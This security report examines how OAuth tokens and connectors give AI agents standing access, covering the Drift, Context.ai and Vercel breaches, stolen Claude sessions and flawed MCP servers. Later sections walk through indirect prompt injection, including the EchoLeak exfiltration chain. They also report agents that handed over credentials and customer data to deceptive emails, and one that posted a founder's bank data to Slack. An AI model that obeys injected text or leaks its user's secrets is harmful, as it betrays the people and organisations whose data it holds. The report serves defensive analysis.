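Revocation can also take time to work. Some services check each access token against a central record, so they can refuse it as soon as the record changes. Others use a self-contained token, which states its permissions and expiry time and carries the authorisation server's digital signature. The service can quickly check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server, but it does not find out if someone has revoked the access. If Ruth's assistant gets a one-hour token of this type at 4.50 pm and an administrator cuts off its access at 5 pm, the token may work until 5.50 pm,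 which is long enough for a program to copy many files.

According to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, administrators can revoke Microsoft 365 refresh tokens, but access tokens work until they expire, by default after an hour.

### Why a connector may outlast its user's account

When Ruth leaves, her employer will probably disable her account in its identity provider. This prevents her from logging in, but it may not stop her connectors.

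Many applications check with the identity provider only at login and then issue their own credentials. Microsoft acknowledges that its identity system, Entra ID, cannot directly revoke a session token issued by another application, so that application has to revoke it. Microsoft's tool for passing on account changes typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, and if an application does not support it, someone has to remove the user manually.

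The identity provider may not control the account that holds the data, either. In the forum thread *Block users from accessing gmail while suspended in Okta*, an administrator found that people suspended in Okta could still read their Gmail on their phones. An Okta employee replied that a suspension only prevents new logins through Okta and that the administrator would have to end the Google sessions in Google's settings.

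Some credentials belong to the whole organisation even though one employee created them. In *OAuth 2.0 Access / Refresh Token*, a forum thread at the customer-database company HubSpot, a developer deleted a test user and found that the tokens that user had authorised still returned data. Someone replied that HubSpot installs an integration for the entire customer account, so deleting the user who approved it does not cancel its tokens. This is only one test and one reply, but the explanation fits how such integrations usually work. An API key that Ruth generated and pasted into the assistant's settings could also keep working after her account is deleted.

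A Slack user token lets an app act for a member, and Slack revokes it when the company deactivates that member. A bot token lets the app act on its own behalf, and Ussery (2026), an engineer at Slack, explains that it stays active regardless of who installed the app. Slack recommends bot tokens to developers partly so that a useful tool doesn't fail because one person resigned.

The University of Michigan warns on its Slack support page that when a workspace administrator leaves, the apps that person installed stop working for everyone, with no notice to the remaining members. Slack says in its help pages that apps that need a particular member's permissions may shut down completely, which could explain this. An employer therefore cannot assume that a departure will have the right effect on every app.

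Google advises employers to change a departing employee's password, then review and revoke any remaining OAuth tokens. In 2023, Nudge put the average at ten grants per user and noted that removing each one took several clicks. Nudge sells a product that automates this work, so it has a reason to stress how tedious it is, but at that average a company with 20 departures a month would have about 200 grants to remove.

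### Signals that cut off access early

Microsoft has tried to close the one-hour gap with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra ID notifies the services that hold the data when a user's status changes. Those services can then refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it has not expired, which avoids the limit CISA describes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the feature's public preview to October 2020 and its general availability to January 2022.

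Five events trigger a notice from Entra ID: an administrator disables or deletes the account, someone changes or resets the password, someone turns on multifactor authentication for the user, an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens, or Microsoft's software rates the user as high-risk. Removing a single app doesn't trigger one, so if Ruth keeps her job but disconnects the sales assistant, the assistant's last access token may keep working for its full hour.

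lydiagraslie explains in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that the notices also reach only services enabled for the scheme. Those services then act within minutes. A company that uses the scheme with Microsoft's own mail service gets no benefit from it at an outside connector that never receives the notices.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is an open standard for sending such notices between companies. An identity provider could use it to tell an AI vendor that Ruth has left, and the vendor could then delete her tokens. Both companies have to support the standard, and the vendor has to act on the notice rather than just log it. It is unclear how many connectors do this, so an employer should ask each vendor what its product does when a notice arrives.

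### The case for ending standing access

The delays above would matter less if agents had no standing access to revoke. The argument for ending standing access has three premises: software needs access only at known moments, a system can issue a new credential at each of them, and doing so adds little burden. All three are harder to defend for an agent that handles mail overnight, such as an assistant that drafts replies to customers in other time zones while its user, Ruth, sleeps.

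The first premise fits nearly all the ordinary apps that Li and colleagues studied. It fits the overnight assistant less well, because mail arrives whenever a customer in Singapore sends it. But Google's server detects each arrival, so each message could trigger the access needed to process it. The assistant may not need to react at once, either. If Ruth only reads the drafts at 8 am, it could process the whole night's mail at 7 am, a time known in advance.

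The second premise is harder to satisfy while Ruth is asleep. A service can refuse to issue refresh tokens and make her log in whenever an access token expires. *Access Token Lifetime* notes that this rules out applications that have to sync data continually. A refresh token would let those applications keep syncing, but it is itself standing access.

Slack partly solves this problem for automated workflows that run on its platform. When a step in a workflow starts, Slack issues a token that expires after 15 minutes or when the step ends, whichever comes first, and the app cannot renew it. This is a just-in-time credential, which a system issues for a task when the task begins. It works without a person present because Slack starts the step itself.

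Ruth's employer could build something similar for mail. A small program under its control would hold the lasting permission, so the AI vendor would no longer have it. When a message arrived, the program would give the assistant a token that lasted a few minutes. It could first check that Ruth still works for the company. This seems a real improvement, although a thief who broke into the program would gain everything it held. Storing a token after it is no longer needed creates the same kind of risk, as the thefts involving Vercel and the sales chatbot Drift show.

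The third premise holds for machines but often not for people. Exchanging a refresh token takes one web request, whereas asking Ruth again takes her attention. If she had ten grants that each expired weekly, she would get 520 approval requests a year, about two every working day. With a 90-day limit, she would get about 40. Frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people accept whatever appears so they can get on with their work. They may then approve a malicious app as readily as a familiar one.

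Providers have long treated these interruptions as a problem. In *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD*, Simons (2017) presented Microsoft's policy, under which tokens expire after 90 days without use but have no maximum age, as a way to eliminate unnecessary sign-in prompts. The post does not measure how much less carefully people read prompts when they see more of them, an effect that is plausible but hard to quantify.

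Connections also break when tokens expire, which gives AI vendors a reason to oppose expiry. Replit's *Debugging Salesforce connectors* tells administrators how to keep the connection to Replit's AI coding tools from expiring by making the refresh token valid until someone revokes it. Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends refresh tokens that last at most 90 days and access tokens that last 15 minutes. An administrator who follows Replit's advice avoids a support request but may leave a connection open for years.

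The assistant works overnight, which is a good reason not to ask Ruth about every message, but it does not need indefinite permission. Watson suggests that an application warn its user before a grant expires and ask for renewal the next time the user is present. The authorisation server could also provide a page where the user extends the grant, which would keep the existing refresh token working. With a 30-day grant, Ruth would renew access about twelve times a year, during working hours, and the assistant could still handle her mail every night. If she stopped needing the assistant, its access would end within 30 days even if nobody remembered to remove it.

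## Stolen tokens and unguarded connections

When access lasts for months, a thief has months to find and use the token. A bearer token works for anyone with a copy, so the thief also avoids the login checks. Google checked Ruth's password, and perhaps a code from her phone, before issuing the token, but it doesn't repeat those checks each time the assistant requests her mail.

According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, passkeys and similar login methods have made it harder to take over an account with a password, but they do not stop an attacker from using a stolen session token or API key.

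A stolen refresh token takes slightly more work to use. Under the 2012 OAuth standard, a vendor's server has to prove its identity, usually with a secret, when it exchanges a refresh token for an access token. A thief can't use the refresh token alone, but one who has broken into the vendor's servers may well find the secret there too, since the vendor's software needs both.

### Why thieves go after vendors

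Ruth's token is one of many that her AI vendor stores. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth hoarding problem* attributes the Vercel breach to this practice of storing many customers' broad, long-lived tokens on one company's servers, where a single break-in exposes them all. Arcade works in agent security and has an interest in the argument, but the Drift theft also fits it.

Pooling tokens does not by itself raise the average loss. If 1,000 companies each keep one token and each has a 1% chance per year of losing it, an average of ten companies lose a token each year. If all 1,000 give their tokens to one vendor that also has a 1% chance per year of a break-in, the average is still ten, but now there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 lose their tokens together. A vendor with good security staff might bring the average down. But thieves choose their targets, and a store of 1,000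 tokens is worth months of work that nobody would put into stealing one.

### The Drift theft of August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many also connected it to their Salesforce customer databases, and some to Google mail or Slack. In August 2025, a thief used Drift's tokens to copy data from the Salesforce databases.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* explains how the thief got the tokens, based on an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. From March to June 2025, the thief had access to the GitHub account of Salesloft, Drift's owner, and used it to download material from several code repositories, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The thief then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-hosting service, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

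After Salesloft published this outline, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the intruder entered either system or why the company kept the tokens in AWS. In a later summary, Mandiant added that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, which work much like API keys, to search for secrets, and took secrets from environment variables (settings that a program reads when it runs). One of those secrets may have given the intruder access to the AWS environment, though Salesloft does not say so.

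*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the thief did with the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The thief first measured the size of each database by counting its support cases (`SELECT COUNT() FROM Case;`), accounts, sales opportunities and users. Another query fetched the names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently. The thief then downloaded the support cases, with one query requesting up to 10,000 at a time.

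Support cases are useful to a thief because people paste passwords and keys into them when they ask for help. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the thief mainly wanted such credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords, tokens to the data-storage service Snowflake and AWS access keys. Long-term AWS key identifiers begin with the letters AKIA, so a simple text search finds them among thousands of cases. One of the sample queries that Clari/Salesloft published also searched for secrets inside Salesforce, before any data was downloaded.

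On 20 August, two days after the last known queries, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This closed the connection but did not disable the credentials the thief had found in the cases. An AWS key copied on 10 August would keep working until its owner replaced it, so Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to search their own records for secrets and change any they found.

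The theft was also wider than Salesloft first thought. The company had said that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Google has said that more than 700 organisations were possibly affected, but it is less clear how many lost data.

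Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each outside application. Salesloft was still urging them to do this in early September, about two weeks after it had revoked the Salesforce tokens.

Drift's language model played no part in the theft. SecurityWeek reported Salesloft's explanation that the intruder came in through the GitHub account, not through a weakness in Drift. The thief then used the chat agent's tokens to query Salesforce directly, so there was no need to trick the agent into revealing anything. A simple contact form with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. The case is good evidence that connecting a vendor to a customer database is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether language models can keep secrets.

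### The Context.ai and Vercel breach of 2026

Drift's customers had at least chosen to use Drift. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, lost data through an AI product that it had never bought. The product was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched for consumers in June 2025. Its agents produced documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. The breach ran as follows:

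1. In about February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a computer at Context.ai, according to Trend Micro. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* adds that an employee had downloaded a cheat for the online game Roblox, and that the malware came with it. Lumma is an infostealer, a type of malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies and tokens and sends them to criminals.
2. An intruder got into Context.ai's AWS environment. The company discovered this in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, warned one customer and closed the environment. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) puts the likely theft of some consumer users' OAuth tokens before that closure, but the company learned of it only in April, partly from Vercel.
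3. One token came from a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used it to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, the company's mail and file system, and took over the employee's account there.
4. From the Workspace account, the attacker reached the employee's account on Vercel's own platform and then one of Vercel's internal environments.
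5. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables belonging to Vercel's customers. These can contain API keys, database passwords and signing keys.

Context.ai's statement of 19 April does not mention the infected computer, so the evidence for the first step comes from outside accounts. In one of these, Trend Micro first dated the start of the intrusion to about June 2024, a year before AI Office Suite existed. It later corrected the date to February 2026, which fits Context.ai's own timeline much better.

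Accounts also differ on whether the stolen variables were encrypted. Forrester writes that the attackers took the credentials that were "not encrypted". Vercel (2026), in the bulletin it closed on 16 October, says that the attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, which "decrypt to plaintext". Vercel had therefore encrypted them in storage, but its systems could turn them back into readable text, and so could an intruder with enough access. This kind of encryption protects data on a stolen disk much better than data in a running service. The word "non-sensitive" is also misleading because it refers to a setting that customers controlled, so a database password counted as non-sensitive if nobody had changed the setting.

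The third step is the hardest to explain because an OAuth token normally gives access to certain data, not control of the whole account, and neither company says how the attacker got from one to the other. A token with permission to read mail would let a thief open password-reset messages and login links from other services. That might explain how the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account, but it does not fully explain the takeover of the Google account. Neither company lists the permissions behind "Allow All", so it is hard to say how much a narrower grant would have prevented.

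Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings apparently let an employee grant such broad permissions to an outside app, while Vercel says the incident began at Context.ai. Both are right, and either company could have stopped the attack.

Vercel first described the victims as a limited subset of its customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also warned that Context.ai's Google app might have exposed hundreds of users across many organisations. Vercel's customers had to replace each stolen key, as Drift's customers had to replace those in their support cases. Deleting their Vercel projects would not protect them, because the keys were for other services and still worked there.

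### Stolen Claude sessions

In August 2026, criminals used infostealers, the same general type of malware as at Context.ai, against users of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic identified six malware families, including Lumma. This time the criminals targeted the user's own login. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that a thief who loads a copy of the user's session cookie into another browser can continue the session without being asked for a password or second factor.

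Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* reproduces much of Anthropic's email to affected users. Anthropic believed that general-purpose malware had gathered the cookies along with everything else on the computer, perhaps long before, and that someone had recently begun to pick out the Claude sessions and use them. In the abuse Anthropic described, the thieves used up the limited amount of model usage included in paid plans.

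Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in the UK, saw his Claude usage rise from 45% to 55% of his allowance after he had stopped his Claude-related services. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), Anthropic told him that someone had used a stolen session key to create OAuth tokens for Claude Code, its programming agent. De Swardt disputes that his own systems were compromised. If Anthropic is right, anyone securing such an account has to cancel both the session key, which is a login cookie, and the tokens created with it.

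Hijackers could also run up charges on some accounts. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) explains that users can buy extra credits and have Claude buy more automatically when the balance runs low. Anthropic signed out the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. But it could not remove the malware, which would copy the new cookie as soon as the user logged in again.

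None of these accounts reports that the thieves read anyone's email or files, though they might have been able to if the user had connected a Google account. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists what Claude can then do, including searching and reading mail, opening files in Google Drive, sending messages and sharing files. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends a message or shares a file. This protects a user against Claude's mistakes, but a thief who controls the session can approve the request. Anthropic also stores retrieved data with the chat it was retrieved in, so a thief could find it in old conversations without using the connector again.

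The thieves may have ignored connected accounts because model usage is easier to sell. Engadget describes services that pool stolen AI accounts and resell access to the models at a discount. Their buyers want a working model and probably have no interest in Ruth's quotations for laboratory equipment. A thief targeting a particular company would be more interested in the accounts connected to the same session.

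Okta's researchers measured the supply of such sessions in a collection of stolen data that criminals gave away on 2 August 2026. It covered 5,871 infected computers:

| Provider | Computers with a login token | Different tokens | Not yet expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 |

An unexpired token may still fail, for example because the user has logged out or the company accepts connections only from certain addresses. The collection was also a free sample that criminals used as advertising, so it may not be typical. Even so, about 94% of the Google tokens were within their stated lifetime, compared with 29% of Anthropic's. A thief with data from one of these computers could often have reached the Google account directly, without going through Claude.

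### MCP servers with weak or missing login checks

An attacker does not need a stolen token to connect to a server that requires no authentication. Of the 7,973 live remote MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 40.55% had no authentication and another 29% relied on a fixed token or key.

The researchers found 28,715 possible addresses through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for devices and services on the internet. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 servers that responded correctly. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the results by hand and found one mistake, so the total seems sound for servers that these search engines index.

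The 40.55% figure probably overstates the risk. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers, though they do not say how many, and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One serious exception was a server that a company had built for its customer database. It was meant for internal use but had no authentication, so anyone who found its address could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

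#### How the researchers chose 119 servers to test

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers had set up OAuth. Of the 2,428 servers that used it, they kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, because the others would each have required manual registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication and 7 that skipped the user's part of the process. Another 573 could not go through the full test, including 316 behind strict company access controls and 207 with connection or other failures. That left 119, about 5% of the servers with OAuth.

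All 119 had at least one flaw, and the researchers counted 325 in total:

| Flaw | Servers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any return address from an unknown program | 114 | Authorisation codes go to an attacker's site |
| Does not insist on proper PKCE | 81 | Someone who intercepts a code can redeem it |
| Does not show the return address on the consent page | 72 | The user cannot see where the code will go |
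| Checks a known program's return address poorly | 28 | An attacker substitutes another address |
| Accepts made-up program identifiers | 12 | An attacker poses as a familiar app |
| Requires PKCE from the agent but omits it on the onward connection | 12 | The second connection is weaker than the first |
| Lets someone alter the return address during the onward connection | 7 | Authorisation codes go to an attacker's site |
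| Accepts a code more than once | 6 | A thief can reuse an old code |
| Uses a missing or predictable value to match replies to requests | 3 | An attacker can attach the wrong account to a session |

The rows add up to 335, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off.

The most common flaw allows an attack in which the victim sees only genuine pages. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives a return address on the attacker's site. The server issues an identifier, which the attacker puts in a login link and persuades Ruth to click. She logs in on the real page and approves the request. The server then sends the authorisation code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the request and already has the one-time value.

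The 119 servers are a poor guide to other servers because of how they were selected. All of them allowed automatic registration, and the most common flaw was a careless form of this feature, so servers without it cannot have that flaw. The researchers also had to leave out the 316 servers behind strict access controls, whose operators were probably more careful than average.

Ordinary OAuth providers also usually have at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, which found that 97 of 100 ordinary providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The PKCE results give a better comparison. Attackers could weaken or remove PKCE at 43% of the ordinary providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. This suggests that MCP servers are worse, though the two studies chose their samples differently.

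The researchers confirmed that the weaknesses existed but did not take over real accounts. They received nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for the registration flaw. Most of the serious attacks need a victim to click on a link and approve a request. The rules of July 2026, which begin to phase out dynamic client registration, should reduce the registration problem as servers adopt them.

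### Tokens bound to a key

RFC 9449, an internet standard from 2023, offers a way to make a copied token useless. It defines sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a program that can prove it holds a particular private key. The method is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP):

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When it requests an access token, it sends the public key and a short statement signed with the private key. The authorisation server links the token to that public key.
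3. With every API request, the software sends the token and a newly signed statement that specifies the type of request, the address and the time.
4. The service that holds the data checks the signature against the public key linked to the token, and refuses the request if they do not match.

A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature. Also copying an old signed statement helps little, because the statement covers one type of request to one address and soon expires.

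In the Drift case, the benefit would have depended on where Salesloft kept the private key. The thief could have copied a key stored in a file next to the tokens. The thief sent queries from outside Drift's systems, partly through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Copied access tokens would have failed there if the key had been in a hardware module that signs statements without releasing the key. An intruder still inside Drift's environment could have had the module sign requests, but only until Salesloft closed the way in.

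RFC 9449 does not bind a refresh token to the new key when a vendor's server holds the token, because the server must already prove its identity to use it. The vendor must therefore guard that proof just as carefully. With a well-protected key and secret at Context.ai, a token copied from its AWS environment should have been useless elsewhere, and the attacker would have needed another way into Vercel. Google, Salesforce and every other service that holds the data would also have to support the method.

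The Claude thefts involved browser cookies, which RFC 9449 does not cover. A related technique, Device Bound Session Credentials, ties a login session to a key on the user's computer. Okta notes that Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support it, but each website has to add support as well. The technique would stop a thief from using a copied cookie on another computer, but malware could still send requests from the infected computer.

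Key-bound tokens would not protect the open customer database, which required no token. They also would not stop the registration attack, in which the server issues a new token directly to the attacker. The attacker could supply a key like any other program and then pass every check.

### Token vaults

A token vault is a separate service that stores an agent's refresh tokens and gives the agent short-lived access tokens. It can also make requests on the agent's behalf. Because the refresh tokens are not kept with the agent, a thief who copies the agent's files gets much less access.

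How much a vault would have helped at Drift depends on whether the intruder could have posed as Drift's software. A chat agent has to work at any hour for any customer, so the vault would have to release tokens to it automatically. An intruder with Drift's credentials could have requested the tokens one customer at a time. The vault could still limit the damage by blocking requests for hundreds of tokens in an hour, or by releasing only tokens that cannot read support cases. These limits seem worth having, and moving the tokens to another server without them would achieve little.

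A separate service is not enough to protect tokens, as the Context.ai breach shows. The company's agents acted in users' other applications through an outside service, which it does not name. Context.ai does not say whether it or that service stored the tokens, but an intruder in its AWS environment apparently still got at least one that worked.

A vault that serves many AI vendors also recreates the pooling problem on a larger scale. If each employer runs its own vault, a thief has to break into them one by one. This is probably better for large companies, but a small firm may protect a vault less well than a specialist would.

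Even a good vault at Vercel would not have protected the employee's connection, because the employee signed up for AI Office Suite directly and the token went to Context.ai. Blocking unapproved apps would have been more useful, and Google Workspace already lets administrators do this. Anthropic, for example, tells users who see an "Access blocked" message that their administrator may first have to mark Claude as trusted. This setting would probably have stopped the "Allow All" grant at Vercel before Google issued a token.

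Vaults are most useful for MCP servers whose operators now keep a fixed key in a settings file, or that store tokens for connecting to other services. The company with the open customer database had a simpler problem, which an ordinary login check would have solved.

A vault offers the least protection against someone who has stolen a Claude session. The thief can have Claude request the mail without ever seeing the Google token, and the vault releases the token because the request comes from an authorised agent.

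## Agents that misuse valid access

An agent can send company data to the wrong place even when nobody has stolen a credential. The token is genuine, the right software presents it and its scopes cover the request, so the service accepts it. The fault lies in what the agent chose to read or where it sent the data. An outsider may have manipulated that choice, or the agent may have made a mistake on its own.

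### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to do something that it is authorised to do but they are not. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form a computer could run, recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

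The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own special permission, and it could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the user didn't have.

Ruth's sales assistant is in a similar position. It acts with Ruth's authority, but a stranger without that authority can influence what it does by emailing her. The compiler received the file name through an input meant for file names, whereas a language model receives the developer's instructions, Ruth's request and the retrieved emails as one stretch of text. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that the model treats all of this text as potential instructions, and that software can't check free-form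 language as strictly as a database query. Developers label the different parts and train models to disregard instructions in retrieved content. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will disregard them.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too, and they would solve part of the problem. If Ruth's assistant held references only to the 40 messages it needed, instructions in an email could not make it open the payroll folder, but it could still forward one of the 40 messages to the wrong person.

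### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The content might be an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a note in a customer record. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, only a way to put text where the agent will find it. For example, if an agent reads an employee's inbox, anyone who knows the employee's address can email instructions to it.

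Data theft by this method needs three conditions, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

- The agent can read private data.
- It also reads content that outsiders can write.
- It has some way to send data out.

Ruth's assistant meets all three conditions, because her mailbox alone meets the first two and the `gmail.compose` scope meets the third. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, though an injected instruction could still make an agent with write access damage records. The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because an agent may be able to send data out without a tool for sending messages.

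### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability of this sort in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's mail and files. Copilot could not send emails on its own. Researchers at the security company Aim Security nevertheless found a way to extract data with a single incoming email. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions phrased as ordinary business requests to a human reader. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions doesn't recognise them.
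2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, using the employee's own permissions.
3. Following the hidden instructions, Copilot adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains confidential text from the documents. Copilot normally removes outside links, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service contacts the attacker's server, which records the address and the text in it.

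The employee never had to click on anything and would have noticed at most a broken image. Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the details in June. EchoLeak showed that the theft was possible in a product companies already used, although Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims.

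According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing images and the unusual links from incoming outside content. This closes one route for data to leave, but instructions and data remain mixed in the same text. Similar flaws soon appeared elsewhere. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes one in a Slack connector that Anthropic had published, which let data leave through the preview that Slack generates for a link. In another, researchers put instructions into a web enquiry form that Salesforce's agent would later read. Salesforce's list of approved sites still included an expired domain that anybody could buy for $5.

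### Tests of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform launched in November 2025. Users connect it to a language model of their choice and can let it read mail, change files and run commands. Okta, which sells identity management for AI agents, and Varonis, which sells data security, published tests of it in 2026. Both companies benefit from alarming results.

Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, report one-off demonstrations at Okta, without counting how often each one worked. In the most striking, they asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The agent pasted its whole store of credentials into the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, though nobody had asked for them. But the agent was running on `dolphin-mistral:7b`, a small model with the usual restrictions removed, which few companies would choose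 for office work.

The demonstrations with mainstream models relied on stronger assumptions. In one, an attacker had already taken over the Telegram account through which the owner controlled an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker got the agent to display an OAuth token on the owner's screen, restarted it so that it lost track of what it had done, and then had it send a screenshot. The agent had no obvious way to detect that someone other than its owner was writing, so this mainly shows the danger of controlling an agent through a chat account. In another test, which needed less trickery, the agent supplied a refresh token when asked, then warned that the token was now exposed and should be revoked. Kirk and Daly also found that Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and became more cautious for the rest of the conversation.

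In Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), researchers gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox full of realistic but invented business data and sent it four deceptive emails. They used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two sets of instructions. The generic set covered only productivity, while the strict set also told the agent to beware of phishing and to verify senders before acting.

| Email | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
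|---|---|---|
| "Dan", supposedly the team lead, needs access to a test system during an emergency | Sent cloud keys, database passwords and server logins | Sent them too |
| A colleague working from home wants this week's customer export | Sent records of 247 customers | Sent them too |
| A gift card is waiting behind a link | Opened the page and entered made-up details before recognising the fraud | Blocked it |
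| A timesheet app asks for OAuth consent | Inspected the request and stopped before consenting | Did the same |

Varonis does not state how many times it ran each scenario, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. It says the strict instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates", but it publishes no rates, and the instructions made no difference in the two scenarios where data leaked. It also concludes that agents are worse than people at judging a colleague's odd request, but it tested no people, and office workers do fall for emails like Dan's.

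Varonis calls these attacks agent phishing and distinguishes them from prompt injection because the email makes an open request instead of hiding an instruction. A filter that searches for hidden instructions will therefore miss a polite request for a spreadsheet. But in both kinds of attack the agent is a confused deputy, because an outsider's text directs how it uses its owner's authority.

The first failure also had a simple remedy. Dan's email came from an outside Gmail account, and conventional software can check an address against the staff directory more reliably than a model responding to an apparent emergency. Varonis recommends a related control, which requires a person to approve the agent's emails to anyone it has not corresponded with before.

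### Why a low success rate still matters

Larger tests give a better idea of how often manipulation succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models in 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. In general, more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

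These models date from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are best read as a recent baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI company Reflection about its own model, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, with private data theft among the goals. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest against complete agent products. This should be more informative for companies, since a product's other safeguards may stop an attack that works on its model.

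An agent that reads mail continuously may face hundreds of attacks rather than a handful, so even a 0.5% success rate may be unsafe. The first two success rates below come from the competition, and the other figures are invented. The figures assume that each hostile email has the same independent chance of success, *p*, so the chance that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per email | 50 hostile emails a year | 250 hostile emails a year |
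|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.05% | 2.5% | 12% |

Even at the 0.05% rate in the bottom row, a large employer could expect 12 or 13 successful attacks a year if 500 employees each had an agent that received 50 hostile emails annually.

The real chance could be lower or higher. An email that fails once will probably fail again, so 250 copies count as far fewer than 250 independent attempts. Most criminals are also less skilled than people who enter such competitions. But an attacker can often rent the same model, try hundreds of versions in private and send only the one that works. Even a successful injection causes a loss only if the agent has access to something valuable and a way to send it out.

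### Mistakes without an attacker

At the start of October 2026, an AI agent posted a monthly financial audit for Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, in his company's Slack channel for executives. The post appeared under Mac's name and showed his bank balances and itemised spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym he was building. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) draws its account from Mac's own posts and screenshots. The agent was one of the "AI teammates" provided by Grok Bot, a product from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. When Mac objected, the agent accepted the blame and went to delete the message.

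Reports differ on the cause of the leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, attributes it to several agents sharing one cloud computer. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), blames a mix-up between the names of chats. Both may be right. Sharing a computer could explain how an agent had access to both the bank data and the company's Slack, and confusion over names could explain why it picked the channel it did.

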